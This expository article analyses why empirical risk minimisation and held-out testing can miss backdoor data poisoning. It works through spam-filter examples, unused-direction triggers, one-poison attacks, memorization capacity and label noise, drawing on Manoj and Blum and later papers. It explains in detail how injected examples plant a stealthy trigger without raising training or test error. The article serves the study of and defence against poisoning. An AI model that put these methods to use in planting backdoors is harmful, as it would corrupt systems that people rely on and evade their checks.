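# Why empirical risk minimisation alone can miss a corrupted training set

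## What empirical risk minimisation reports, and what counts as corruption

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the basic rule for fitting a model to data, is to choose from a fixed set of candidate models one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. The theory assumes that those examples are a fair sample of the data the model will meet later. Data poisoning breaks that assumption. An attacker adds their own examples to the training set, and in a *backdoor* attack those examples train the model to behave normally on ordinary inputs but give an answer of the attacker's choosing on any input that carries a particular mark, the *trigger*. Anyone who trains on such a set by ERM sees two figures, the error on the training set and the error on fresh clean data, and both can be close to zero. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) defines the attack mathematically,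 and precisely enough to work out what one can infer from those two figures.

### Learning from labelled examples

In spam filtering, each email has a label, spam or not spam, and a filter (a *model*, or *hypothesis*) is a function h that assigns one of the two labels to every possible email. Emails come from a probability distribution D, which the learner does not know. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) define the *true error* of h as the probability that h mislabels an email drawn at random from D, and its *training error* as the fraction of the training emails that it mislabels. A filter that mislabels 30 of 1,000 training emails has a training error of 3%. The learner can compute the training error but not the true error, so practitioners estimate the true error by the *test error*, the fraction of labelled emails kept out of training that h mislabels.

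Before seeing any data, the learner fixes a *hypothesis class* H, the set of models it may choose from. For example, given a list of 1,000 words, H could contain one filter per word, which flags any email containing that word. ERM returns a member of H with the lowest training error. If several members tie, it may return any of them.

The hypothesis class has to be limited. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a naive filter that memorises every email the user has marked as spam and blocks new mail only if it matches one of them. It has zero training error but lets through any spam it has not seen before. This is overfitting, and testing the filter on held-out emails reveals it immediately.

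*Uniform convergence* guarantees that, with enough examples, training error is close to true error for every model in the class at the same time, which rules out overfitting. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2023) describes this with a phrase from the machine-learning theorist Mikhail Belkin, "what you see is what you get". For a finite class H, the textbook bound shows that ln(2|H|/δ)/(2ε²) examples are enough to bring every training error within ε of its true error with probability 1 − δ. For the 1,000 one-word filters, 2,120 emails are enough to bring every training error within five percentage points of its true error with 95% probability.

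Infinite classes need a different measure of size. The *VC dimension* of a class is the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. Suppose a filter scores each email by its share of capital letters and flags everything above some threshold. There are infinitely many thresholds, but the VC dimension is 1. For any single email, one threshold flags it and another passes it, but for two emails, no threshold flags the lower-scoring one and passes the higher-scoring one.

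A learning problem is *realizable* when some model in H, written h\*, makes no errors on clean data. Spam filtering is realizable, for example, if the user's notion of spam really is a threshold on capital letters. In a realizable problem, ERM always reaches zero training error on a clean training set, and 369 clean emails are enough for the threshold filter to reach a true error of 1% or less with 95% probability. For a general class and n clean examples, the true error of the model ERM returns shrinks at least as fast as (VC/n)·log(n/VC), up to a constant. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2024) derives this standard bound as a step towards finer ones.

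All of these guarantees rest on one premise, that every training example is a fresh, independent draw from D with its correct label.

### The attacker's side

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) showed that about 50 injected images, fewer than one in ten thousand, can violate the premise in a training set of about 600,000. The face-recognition models trained on this data assigned triggered inputs an identity of the attacker's choice more than 90% of the time. A pair of ordinary reading glasses could serve as the trigger. The attacker knew neither the model nor the rest of the training data.

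Manoj and Blum illustrate the same problem with a spam filter. The attacker takes typical spam, adds something unobtrusive such as an invisible pixel or a special character, labels the result "not spam" and gets it into the training set. The filter learns to associate the mark with legitimate mail. The attacker can then get most spam through by adding the mark, while the filter still appears to the user to work.

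In the formal version, the problem is realizable, each label occurs at least one time in fifty, and the learner uses ERM. The training set S consists of *clean examples*, drawn from D and labelled by h\*, and *injected examples*, which make up a share α of S. A trigger is a *patch function*, which turns one input into another without changing the true label, though the change may be visible. If h\* is a linear rule that scores emails by a weight vector w\*, then adding any fixed vector perpendicular to w\* is a legitimate trigger, because it leaves every score unchanged. If all clean emails lie at distance γ or more from the decision boundary, adding any fixed vector shorter than γ is also a legitimate trigger, because it cannot move a clean email across the boundary.

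The attacker knows D, the true classifier h\* and the family of permitted triggers. The learner can draw samples from D and also knows the family of triggers, but knows neither h\* nor which trigger the attacker picked. The attacker chooses a target label, a trigger and a number m, then takes m random inputs whose true label is not the target, applies the trigger, relabels them and adds them to S. Manoj and Blum count the attack as a success under three conditions:

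- Every injected example carries the trigger and the target label, and that label is wrong.
- Some model in H has zero error on the whole of S, clean and injected examples together.
- However many clean examples the learner has, ERM on S returns, with high probability, a model that gives the target label to nearly all triggered inputs of the other class.

The zero-error condition requires the attack to be stealthy, so an attack that forces some training error does not count as a success, even if the backdoor works. The clause about the number of clean examples means that the learner cannot defeat the attack by adding more clean data. Manoj and Blum do not list low error on clean inputs as a condition because it follows from uniform convergence once the clean set is large enough.

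The attacker in this model knows far more than the one in the face-recognition experiments. The learner is also well informed, because it has a list of the tricks the attacker might use, which few real spam filters have. Realizability is a strong assumption for real mail, where people disagree about whether newsletters are spam. The model also leaves out *clean-label* attacks, where the attacker cannot change the labels. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that these typically need more poisoned examples but are more realistic. Manoj (2025), in *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science*, kept the 2021 threat model and success conditions.

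On this account, whether an example is corrupted depends on where it came from. A newsletter that a user marks as spam by mistake has the wrong label, but it isn't corrupted, because nobody injected it.

### Detection by ERM alone

Training error is a plain average over S, and the origin of an example does not enter into it. It splits as

training error = (1 − α) × error on clean examples + α × error on injected examples,

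but the learner sees only the left-hand side. Suppose that 1% of the emails are injected. The true filter h\* gets every clean email right and every injected one wrong, so its training error is 1%. A filter with the backdoor gets both kinds "right" and scores zero. ERM therefore discards the true filter and returns one that agrees with the attacker on every injected email.

*Detection by ERM alone* means deciding whether S is corrupted using only the minimum training error over H, the model that ERM returns, and that model's error on held-out clean data. A method that uses anything else goes beyond ERM alone. Examples include using a different loss function, knowing the likely triggers, comparing individual examples with trusted data, and training repeatedly on parts of S.

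It may seem generous to include the returned model, since in principle one could study it for signs of a backdoor. It helps less than one would expect. When the attack succeeds, the returned model has zero error on all of S, so it also has zero error on the clean part of S. ERM could therefore have returned the very same model from the clean part alone. Any rule that raises an alarm over this model and its two error figures would have to raise the same alarm over a perfectly clean set that happened to produce it. (A learner who knew how ties are broken, say in favour of small weights, might do better, but that is already more than ERM provides.)

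Availability attacks, an older kind of poisoning, aim to make the model useless and are easier to notice than backdoors. NIST gives the example of spam emails stuffed with long runs of words from legitimate mail. A filter trained on them starts to flag legitimate mail as well, until its owner stops using it. NIST observes that such attacks are usually detectable from standard metrics such as accuracy or precision, which fall sharply. Testing on held-out clean data can therefore expose an availability attack, but not a backdoor, because clean emails do not contain the trigger. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) still opens with the problem that backdoored image classifiers stay accurate on benign inputs, so conventional evaluation tends to miss them.

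The held-out data must also be clean. If the learner splits one poisoned pool into training and validation sets, the validation set also contains injected examples, and the backdoored model scores better on it than the true classifier would.

### Three questions that often get merged

"Detecting a backdoor" can mean finding out whether the training set is corrupted, which of its examples are injected, or whether the model trained on it is safe to use. Answering one of these questions often doesn't answer the others.

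An alarm about the whole training set may not identify any particular bad email. A corrupted set does not always produce an unsafe model, since the attacker may have injected too few examples or picked a problem where no backdoor fits. Training on a clean set can still produce an unsafe model, because ERM constrains the model only on the training emails. One of the models tied for the lowest training error may let through every email that contains an odd invisible character, even though no attacker was involved.

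The literature mostly sorts defences by what they operate on. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) divides them into data-level methods, which find and filter out poisoned samples, and model-level methods, which detect or repair a poisoned model. *RPP* (2026) makes the same distinction between an earlier certified method, which inspects a trained model for compromise, and its own, which identifies poisoned training samples. This scheme has no separate category for deciding whether a training set is corrupted at all, although that is the question a low training error seems to answer.

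Yang and colleagues' results show that making a model safe and identifying corrupted examples are separate questions in practice. Their defender does not know whether the training set is poisoned, what share of it is poisoned, or what the trigger and target label are. The defender does have a few trusted images, 30 per class by default, which the method uses to pick out suspicious training examples. Averaged over the attacks tested on each dataset, the method catches more than 99.5% of the injected images and wrongly flags fewer than 2% of the clean ones, and models retrained on the remaining images follow the trigger less than 1% of the time. This is a good result for the model's safety, but a flag on an individual image is weaker evidence of poisoning than these rates suggest. In a set of 50,000 images with 500 injected, a false positive rate of 2% would flag 990 clean images, about two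 for every injected one.

The claim about ERM is only that low error does not prove the training set is clean. For some learning problems and attacks, the training error is zero and the error on clean data is near zero even though the backdoor is present. This does not mean that every attack stays hidden. Manoj and Blum point out that their attacks work because the learner uses ERM, and that someone who knows more about the problem in advance and uses a better rule can sometimes tell that the set is corrupted.

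## Why training error and test error both stay low

Clean data often leave part of a model undetermined. An attacker can use that part to plant a backdoor without raising either the training error or the error on clean test data. Manoj and Blum's proof has two steps. First, some model in the hypothesis class fits the clean and injected examples together, so ERM reaches zero training error. Second, uniform convergence applies separately to the clean examples and the injected examples, so any model with zero training error is accurate on clean inputs and gives the attacker's chosen label to inputs containing the trigger.

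### An example with two features

Suppose a spam filter records two numbers for each email. The first, x₁, is 1 if the wording resembles legitimate mail and −1 if it resembles spam. The second, x₂, counts an invisible character that ordinary mail never contains. The filter labels the email +1 (not spam) if the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive and −1 (spam) if it is negative.

The clean part of the training set has 500 legitimate emails at (1, 0) and 500 spam emails at (−1, 0). The attacker adds one invisible character to a spam email, which moves it to (−1, 1). The attacker then labels it +1 and injects 50 copies. The poisoned share α is 50/1,050, or 4.8%.

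| Training emails | Label in the training set | Score with weights (1, 0) | Score with weights (1, 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 clean at (1, 0) | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| 500 clean at (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 50 injected at (−1, 1) | +1 | −1 | 1 |

The true filter has weights (1, 0). It disagrees with the labels on the 50 injected emails, so its training error is 4.8%. The weights (1, 2) have zero training error, so ERM ranks them above the true filter. Many other weights also have zero training error, and ERM may return any of them, but they all satisfy w₁ > 0, which the clean emails require, and w₂ > w₁, which the injected emails require. Every such filter passes spam that carries the invisible character.

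Every clean email has x₂ = 0, so w₂ has no effect on its score, and the filters (1, 0) and (1, 2) score all clean mail identically, including any held out for testing. Clean data therefore can't determine w₂, however many clean emails we add. Preferring small weights doesn't help either, because (1, 2) is the shortest weight vector that puts every training email's score at least 1 on the correct side of zero.

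### Step one: one model fits both parts

Manoj and Blum's Theorem 3 extends this example to any filter whose score is a weighted sum of features. The features can be arbitrary fixed functions of the email, such as word counts or products of word counts, so the filter's boundary need not be a straight line in the original measurements. The theorem assumes that some features are zero on all clean emails. It also assumes three things about the trigger:

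- It leaves every feature that clean emails use unchanged, which guarantees that the true label stays the same.
- It makes at least one unused feature nonzero.
- It never makes an unused feature positive on some emails and negative on others, because a single weight on that feature has to push all of them towards the target label.

Under these assumptions, adding one weight to the true filter gives a model with zero training error. The weight is on the chosen unused feature and has size 2R/q, with the sign that favours the target label. Here R is the largest absolute score that the true filter gives to any email in the training set, and q is the smallest absolute value of the chosen feature among the injected emails.

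Clean emails keep their old scores, because the feature is zero on them. An injected email's score starts at most R on the wrong side of zero and moves at least 2R towards the target, so it ends at least R on the target side. The new model therefore agrees with every label in the training set. In the two-feature example, R and q are both 1, so the recipe adds a weight of 2, which gives (1, 2).

The lowest possible training error is zero because this model achieves it, so any model ERM returns also has zero training error, even if it is a different one.

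### Step two: each part is a fair sample

The guarantees for ERM apply to each of the two parts of the poisoned training set, though not to the set as a whole. The clean part is a fair sample of ordinary emails with their true labels. The injected part is a fair sample of triggered emails from the non-target class, all carrying the target label. A model with zero error on the whole set has zero error on each part, so the guarantees imply that it is accurate on new clean emails and gives the target label to new triggered ones.

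An explicit version of the guarantee appears as a lemma in Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*. With probability at least 1 − δ over a sample of n examples, every model in the class with zero error on the sample has true error at most

(2/n) · (VC · log₂(2en/VC) + log₂(2/δ)).

Suppose the VC dimension is 10, δ is 5% for each part, and the attacker injects 5,000 emails. The bound then gives the following guarantees, which hold together with probability at least 90%:

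| Clean emails | Injected emails | Poisoned share α | Error on clean mail, at most | Triggered spam the filter still catches, at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 4.8% | 0.33% | 4.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.50% | 0.039% | 4.8% |
| 10,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.05% | 0.0046% | 4.8% |

The last column is the same in every row because it depends only on the number of injected emails. As the clean set grows, the filter becomes more accurate on clean mail, but the backdoor remains just as effective.

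Let ε_clean be the error one is willing to accept on clean inputs and ε_adv the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail. Manoj and Blum state that the clean part needs on the order of (VC + log(1/δ))/ε_clean examples and the injected part on the order of (VC + log(1/δ))/ε_adv. This is slightly too optimistic for ERM, because its classical guarantee multiplies the VC term by log(1/ε). In their summary of the literature in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) say that no learner that has to output a member of the class can avoid that factor in general. Hanneke removed it by taking a majority vote over many ERM models. The difference changes how many emails the attacker needs, but it doesn't affect the argument.

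### Why the count matters and the share does not

In the two-feature example, one injected email would have been enough because all the spam sits at one point. But the true filter scores some real spam just below zero and some far below, and the trigger has to lift nearly all of it above zero. If the filter passes one injected email, the trigger has enough weight to lift that email and any spam that scores higher, but perhaps not spam that scores lower.

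Suppose the weights on the ordinary features are fixed and the trigger adds the same amount to every score. The filter will then catch a new triggered email only if that email scores lower than all m injected ones, which has a probability of at most 1/(m + 1), or at most 1% with 99 injected emails. The general bound requires more injected emails because ERM also chooses the other weights after seeing the data, and the VC dimension measures how much freedom it has in that choice.

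When zero training error is achievable, ERM returns a model that fits every training example, even a single injected email among a million clean ones. The true filter's training error, α, falls towards zero as the clean set grows, but ERM still selects a model with no errors instead. A learner that tolerates 1% training error could keep the true filter once α fell below 1%, but it could equally return the backdoored one.

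An attacker who can slip 5,000 messages into a mail provider's training data does not need to know whether the provider has collected a hundred thousand emails or ten million.

### Unused directions

Clean data can fail to constrain part of a model even when every feature varies. Suppose a filter records both the length stated in an email's header and the email's actual length, and the two always agree in clean mail. Both numbers vary from email to email, but their difference is always zero. A trigger that raises one and lowers the other by the same amount moves an email in a direction in which clean emails never vary.

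Manoj and Blum's Corollary 4 covers this case for linear filters. Suppose each email has d features but all clean emails lie in a subspace of s dimensions, with s smaller than d. Then any fixed nonzero vector perpendicular to that subspace works as a trigger when added to an email. The proof changes coordinates so that s axes lie along the subspace and the other d − s are perpendicular to it. The clean data are zero on the perpendicular axes, so those axes are unused features and Theorem 3 applies. Manoj and Blum call such a model overparameterized because it has more weights than the clean data can determine. They later use a quantity called memorization capacity to measure this spare capacity in general.

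The attacker has to know the data's subspace to use Corollary 4 directly, but Theorem 5 removes that requirement when d is large enough. The attacker adds a unit vector in a random direction of the d-dimensional space. Its length is spread roughly evenly over all d dimensions, so the part inside the data's s-dimensional subspace has length about √(s/d). With s = 10 and d = 10,000, that is about 0.03, so nearly all of the vector is perpendicular to the data.

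The small part inside the subspace cannot change an email's true label if it is shorter than γ, the distance between the clean data and the decision boundary (the *margin*). Its typical length, √(s/d), is below γ when d exceeds s/γ². Manoj and Blum's exact condition is that d is at least of order s·log(s/δ)/γ². The logarithm ensures that, with high probability, the random vector is nearly perpendicular to all s directions of the subspace at once. If γ is 0.1 in the example above, the typical shift of 0.03 is well below the margin.

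The published proof then applies Corollary 4, which strictly requires an exactly perpendicular trigger. The second step of the proof still holds if the model puts its extra weight only on the perpendicular part of the trigger, where clean emails score zero, and makes that weight large enough to outweigh the small shift inside the subspace.

So the attacker can choose the trigger without looking at any data, but still needs emails of the non-target class to put it on. For spam this is hardly a restriction.

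### When the data fill every direction

Real measurements usually contain some noise in every direction, so an exactly unused direction may not exist. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, studied this case for linear models trained with a penalty on large weights. Their clean data form two overlapping clouds, one per label, spread across every dimension. The attacker takes a fixed share of the training examples from one class, adds the trigger and flips the labels. For squared loss, they proved that the best trigger direction is the one in which the clean data vary least. An unused direction is the extreme case, with zero variance.

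When the clouds of data points overlap, a model generally cannot fit them perfectly, and here the injected examples can lower accuracy on clean data somewhat. Clean accuracy rises with the strength of the trigger in the training set. This is because a weak trigger leaves the injected examples close to clean examples with the opposite label, so that fitting them distorts the model, while a strong trigger moves them far from the clean examples, where the model can fit them easily.

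The strongest training trigger is best for an attacker only if the trigger can also be strong at test time. Flynn and colleagues kept the test-time trigger fixed, as when an attacker can only put a small sticker on a road sign. For squared loss, the model's weight along the trigger direction is then proportional to r/(b + cr²), where r is the strength of the trigger in training and b and c are positive constants. As r increases, the weight rises, peaks and then falls, because a model can fit a very strong trigger with a very small weight. The attack's success rate follows the same pattern.

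The same three effects appeared in ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, when it was trained to separate two classes of the CIFAR-10 image collection with 5% of the training set poisoned. The proofs do not cover that network, but the experiment suggests the effects are not limited to linear models.

### One injected example

Manoj and Blum's guarantee can require many injected examples. A linear filter with 57 features and an offset has VC dimension 58. For a backdoor that fails at most 1% of the time, with δ = 5%, (VC + log(1/δ))/ε_adv is about 6,100 before any constant factor. This number is sufficient but not always necessary. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that one injected example can be enough for linear classification and linear regression.

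Their learner differs slightly from the one in Manoj and Blum's theorems. For classification it chooses weights w that minimise the regularised hinge loss,

½‖w‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − y·(w·x)),

where the sum runs over the training examples and y is the label, +1 or −1. An example adds nothing to the sum once its score is at least 1 on the correct side. The first term penalises large weights, and C sets the balance between the two.

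The attacker doesn't see any individual training example, but knows the learning algorithm, the value of C, the number n of training examples, an upper bound R on the length of clean examples, and a bound B on the size of the model's scores. The attacker picks a random direction and injects one example, x_p, which points in that direction and has length r and label +1. It consists only of the trigger, without an email. At test time, the attacker adds B times x_p to an input.

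The proof is short. Suppose the trained model gave x_p a score below 1. At the minimum of the loss, the weight vector equals C times the sum of the training examples that fall short of a score of 1, each multiplied by its label. The injected example would then be in that sum and would add Cr² to its own score. Clean examples can pull the score down, but a random direction in many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to all of them. With high probability every clean example makes an angle with x_p whose cosine is smaller than some number τ, so each can subtract at most CτRr, and all n together at most CnτRr. If r is large enough that

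Cr² − CnτRr > 1,

the score of x_p would exceed 1 after all, which is a contradiction. The model must therefore give x_p a score of at least 1. Adding B·x_p to any clean input raises its score by at least B, which is enough to bring it from the lowest possible value, −B, up to 0, and this classifier labels a score of 0 as +1.

This attack uses a long injected example to make up for having only one. The required length r grows roughly as nτR. With 2,000 training emails and τ = 0.5, the injected example has to be about 1,000 times as long as the longest clean email could be. The guarantee weakens as the clean set grows unless the attacker lengthens the example to match, whereas in Manoj and Blum's result the size of the clean set has no effect on the attack. If the attacker knows an unused direction, the required length no longer depends on n, because the clean examples cannot lower the score.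 Any length above 1/√C is then enough.

Linear regression predicts a number instead of a label, so the attacker has to make the model output an exact value. Peinemann and colleagues therefore also assume that the attacker can query the poisoned model and adjust the strength of the trigger for each input.

#### The effect on clean performance

If the injected example lies in an unused direction, the best poisoned linear model and the best clean one make identical predictions on all clean data, so their errors match on a clean test set of any size. This holds for both classification and regression. The weight vector splits into a part along the unused direction and a part perpendicular to it, and by Pythagoras' theorem the penalty ½‖w‖² splits the same way. Training therefore fits the two parts separately. Only the injected example affects the first part, and only the clean examples affect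 the second, so the second part is the same as it would be without the attack.

For other data the guarantee is weaker. Peinemann and colleagues measure the risk on clean data as the average gap between the model and the best possible predictor. They show that this risk is at most n/(n − 1) times the corresponding risk on the poisoned distribution. With n = 1,000 training examples, the factor is about 1.001. But the bound implies good performance on clean data only if the learner does well on the poisoned distribution. It also assumes that each random draw produces the injected example with probability 1/n, in which case about 37% of training sets would not contain it.

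#### Experiments

Peinemann and colleagues tested the attack on seven public datasets, including emails (about 2,000 for training, with 57 features each), handwritten digits, and photographs of vehicles and animals. They averaged the results over ten random splits. On the classification tasks, a sufficiently long injected example made the model give the attacker's label to every triggered test input. Accuracy on clean test data usually barely changed, but it dropped modestly in some cases. For regression, attackers who could not query the model did worse, though a longer injected example narrowed the gap.

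The injected example could also be much shorter than the theory requires. On three datasets, including the spam collection, it was no longer than the longest clean example. The spam trigger used at test time was also no longer than the longest clean example, but the photograph trigger was about four times as long as the longest clean image. To check the result on unused directions, Peinemann and colleagues added a feature that was zero in all clean data and used it for the attack. The clean and poisoned models gave the same predictions to two decimal places on 100 random test inputs.

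Some of these experiments used neural networks, which the two-step proof does not automatically cover. Manoj and Blum note that VC dimension and traditional uniform convergence do not explain why neural networks perform well on new data. Peinemann and colleagues prove a separate theorem for neural networks, but it requires very wide layers whose weights stay close to their random starting values during training. It also assumes the attacker knows how quickly the network's output changes near the injected example.

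They did not study whether a defender could find the injected example. An example hundreds of times longer than all the others would stand out to anyone who sorted the training set by length, but ERM does not do this sorting.

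## When leftover training error gives corruption away

ERM can learn the invisible character in the two-feature spam filter without misclassifying any clean email, because no clean email contains it. If the clean data instead determine every part of the model, a filter can fit the attacker's examples only by misclassifying clean email. The training error then stays above zero when it should reach zero, so the learner can tell that something is wrong with the data. Manoj and Blum introduce a quantity, *memorization capacity*, that distinguishes the two situations.

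### Memorization capacity

Take a hypothesis class H, a clean distribution D and the true classifier h\*. Also take some family of sets of inputs, for example the sets that the permitted triggers can produce. The class can memorize k sets from this family on top of h\* if the family contains k nonempty, non-overlapping sets X₁, ..., X_k with the following property. For each of the 2ᵏ ways to choose labels b₁, ..., b_k, some model ĥ in H satisfies

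- ĥ(x) = bᵢ for every x in Xᵢ, for all i from 1 to k, and
- ĥ(x) = h\*(x) with probability 1 for x drawn from D.

The memorization capacity of a hypothesis class is the largest number of groups of inputs that the class can label arbitrarily while still giving the right answer on clean data.

These sets always have probability zero under D. One model labels all of X₁ "spam" and another labels all of it "not spam", yet both agree with h\* on clean emails with probability 1. Since the two models disagree everywhere on X₁, a clean email must land there with probability zero.

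In the two-feature filter, the capacity is 1. The class can memorize the set containing only the triggered email (−1, 1), because the weights (1, 2) pass it, the weights (1, 0) block it, and both filters are right on all clean mail. The class cannot memorize a second set as well. Any filter that is right on clean mail has w₁ > 0, so we can rescale its weights to (1, w₂) without changing any label. As w₂ increases, each email changes its label at most once, so two emails can receive at most three of the four label combinations that memorizing two sets would require.

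The capacity is never larger than the VC dimension, because a class that can memorize k sets can label one point from each in every possible way, so its VC dimension is at least k. The two can be equal. For example, if all clean data sit at the origin, they leave all d weights of a linear filter free, and both quantities are d. A class with a single model has capacity zero.

### Why the attack needs capacity

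Manoj and Blum connect capacity with backdoors using a family of sets, one for each permitted trigger. Each set contains all the inputs the attacker can make by applying that trigger to inputs of the non-target class.

By their Theorem 9, an attack exists if the capacity for this family is at least 1. Then some trigger turns spam into a set X that the class can label freely, so some model in the class passes all of X and agrees with h\* on clean mail with probability 1. That model fits the whole poisoned training set. The rest of the two-step proof is the same as for linear filters. If the capacity is k, the attacker can plant k backdoors at once, each with its own trigger and target label. Each backdoor needs on the order of (VC + log(k/δ))/ε_adv injected examples, so the number per trigger hardly grows with k.

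Theorem 10 is the converse. If the capacity is zero, no attack can meet the success conditions. Suppose an attack did meet them, however small the permitted failure rates, and let X be its set of triggered inputs. If clean inputs landed in X with positive probability, a model that mislabels nearly all of X would also make a noticeable share of errors on clean data. So X must have probability zero. But the backdoored model and h\* give X opposite labels while agreeing on clean data. The class can therefore memorize X, which contradicts the assumption that its capacity is zero.

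### Three learning problems

Manoj and Blum show that a linear filter has a capacity of at least d − s when clean emails with d features lie in a subspace of s dimensions. Each of the d − s unused directions can carry its own trigger, and because these directions are perpendicular, no trigger affects another's weight. With d = 10,000 and s = 10, an attacker could plant at least 9,990 separate backdoors.

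**Linear filters on data that fill a solid region.** Suppose instead that clean emails fill a convex region, such as a ball around the origin, and that every small ball inside the region has positive probability. The boundaries of the true filter and every other filter in the class pass through the origin. Leaving aside inputs exactly on the true boundary, the capacity is zero, because tilting the boundary by even a tiny angle changes the label of a wedge of clean emails.

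The proof also has to rule out disagreements on the region's outer surface, which has probability zero. Suppose a rival filter agreed with the true one everywhere inside but mislabelled a legitimate email on the surface as spam. Because the rival is linear, it would also have to label as spam every point on the line from that email to a spam email in the interior. But the first part of that line passes through the legitimate side of the interior, where the rival must label everything legitimate to agree with the true filter.

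It matters that the clean data here reach the decision boundary. Suppose instead that clean spam fills a disc of radius 1 around (−2, 0), legitimate mail fills a disc of radius 1 around (2, 0), and the true filter has weights (1, 0). The data vary in both directions, so no direction is unused. The weights (1, 0.05) still classify every clean email correctly, because the gap between the discs leaves room to tilt the boundary. If a trigger adds 100 to the second feature, this tilted filter passes all triggered spam. The wide margin, which usually makes a problem easier to learn, gives the attacker capacity here, provided that the trigger can be strong.

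A learner can also have spare capacity when the data cover the entire input space. Suppose an email has one feature, a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true classifier switches between "spam" and "not spam" s times as that number increases. If the learner's class allows up to d switches, the capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down. This is because a model can change the label of a single point by switching just before it and back just after it, which uses at most two spare switches. Since the feature is continuous, each point has probability zero, so changing its label doesn't affect the error on clean emails. With one true switch and nine permitted, the attacker can choose four exact values of the feature as triggers.

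### How much error is left over

In a realizable problem, the lowest training error is at most α, because the true classifier gets only the injected examples wrong. It can be much lower if some model fits the examples with the trigger and gets only a few clean ones wrong.

Suppose again that the filter uses a threshold on capital letters. The share of capitals in clean mail is spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and the true threshold is 50%. This problem has zero capacity, because moving the threshold at all changes the label of some clean mail. The attacker's trigger rewrites spam to have a fixed share of capitals slightly above 50%, and the attacker labels it "not spam". The training set has 9,900 clean emails and 100 injected ones, so α is 1%.

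| Capitals in triggered spam | Training error of the true filter | Expected training error of a filter that obeys the trigger | What ERM typically returns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 1% | 9.9% | A filter close to the true one |
| 50.5% | 1% | 0.495% | A filter with the backdoor |
| 50.01% | 1% | 0.0099% | A filter with the backdoor |

With the trigger at 60%, the leftover error reveals the corruption and the returned filter is safe. At 50.5%, there is still leftover error, but the filter is unsafe. At 50.01%, the model misclassifies about one clean training email on average. In 37% of training sets it misclassifies none, so the training error is exactly zero.

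More clean data helps here, unlike in the earlier problems. With only 100 clean emails, there is a 61% chance that none falls between 50% and 50.5%, in which case even the middle trigger leaves no training error. With 1,000, the chance is 0.7%.

For some artificial classes, no amount of clean data guarantees that a backdoor will leave training error. The proof of Theorem 10 relies on one fixed model that obeys the trigger and makes no clean errors, but a class may contain only increasingly close approximations to such a model. Suppose a class consists of the true filter and filters h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, where hⱼ obeys the trigger but mislabels a share 1/j of clean mail, and the region it mislabels shrinks to nothing as j grows. The capacity is zero because every hⱼ makes some clean errors. Yet any finite clean set misses the mislabelled region of some hⱼ, so ERM returns a backdoored filter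 with zero training error. Theorem 10 therefore needs either an extra condition on the class or a strict reading of the zero-error requirement, in which a single model must fit every clean set the learner might draw.

### Regions that clean data rarely reach

An attacker thus needs only a region of low probability, not zero probability. Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, calculate how low that probability has to be. Their attacker picks each training example with probability α, adds a fixed vector to it and gives it the target label. They do not require zero training error. An attack succeeds if the poisoned model's risk (its average loss) on both clean and triggered inputs is of the same order as the risk of a model trained on clean data.

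Their bounds depend on a tail probability T. This is the chance that a clean input deviates from its class average, measured along the direction of the trigger, by at least a quarter of the trigger's length. If the two classes differ, T is the larger value. For losses such as absolute error, and for a trigger that is long enough relative to the gap between the two class averages in its direction,

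risk on clean inputs ≤ (r + C·T)/(1 − α),

risk on triggered inputs ≤ (r + C·T)/α,

where r is the risk on the poisoned distribution and C is a constant. With more data, r goes to zero for many standard learning methods, while T stays the same for a given trigger. So if T is small, the model can do well on both kinds of input. A matching lower bound shows that a trigger that lands where clean inputs are common does raise the risk.

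For bell-shaped (Gaussian) data that vary in every direction, Wang and colleagues prove that the trigger's length has to grow in proportion to √(ln n), where n is the number of training examples. This is because a model trained on more clean data makes fewer errors, and the attack has to match that lower error. Going from a thousand to a million examples requires a trigger only about 41% longer. If the data do not vary in some direction, an arbitrarily short trigger in that direction is enough, which agrees with the result on unused directions.

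The result for Gaussian data is consistent with Theorem 10, even though linear filters have zero capacity on data that fill the whole space, because it assumes a method flexible enough to approach the best possible predictor on the poisoned data. Such a method can bend its boundary around a remote cluster of injected examples, which a linear filter can't do. The result also assumes that α stays fixed as n grows, and Wang and colleagues leave open when an attack still works if α shrinks towards zero.

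Experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, show how a weak trigger can expose a poisoned training set. A neural network was trained with 5% of the images poisoned, using a two-by-two-pixel patch in the corner as the trigger. With a patch of brightness 1 on a scale from 0 to 255, accuracy on clean digits was 82%. At brightness 15 it was 99%, and the backdoor worked on 97% of triggered images. Someone who expects 99% accuracy would notice 82%, so an attacker has good reason to use the brighter patch.

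### Ordinary label noise

So far, any leftover error has been suspicious because a clean set would have none. Real mail has ambiguous cases and careless labels, so even the best filter makes some errors on it. Suppose experience shows only that this normal error rate is between 1% and 3%, and an attacker injects 0.5%.

Make the case as favourable to detection as possible, so that the model gets every injected email wrong. If the normal rate is ν, the training error is

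0.995 × ν + 0.5%.

When the normal error rate ν is 1.5%, the poisoned training set gives a training error of 1.99%. A clean set with ν = 1.99% would give the same training error, so the learner can't tell the two apart from the error alone. As ν ranges from 1% to 3%, the training error ranges from 1% to 3% on a clean set and from 1.495% to 3.485% on the poisoned set. The learner can therefore be sure of corruption only when the training error is above 3%, which requires ν to be more than 2.51%. If every ν between 1% and 3% is equally likely, the attack goes unnoticed about three times out of four.

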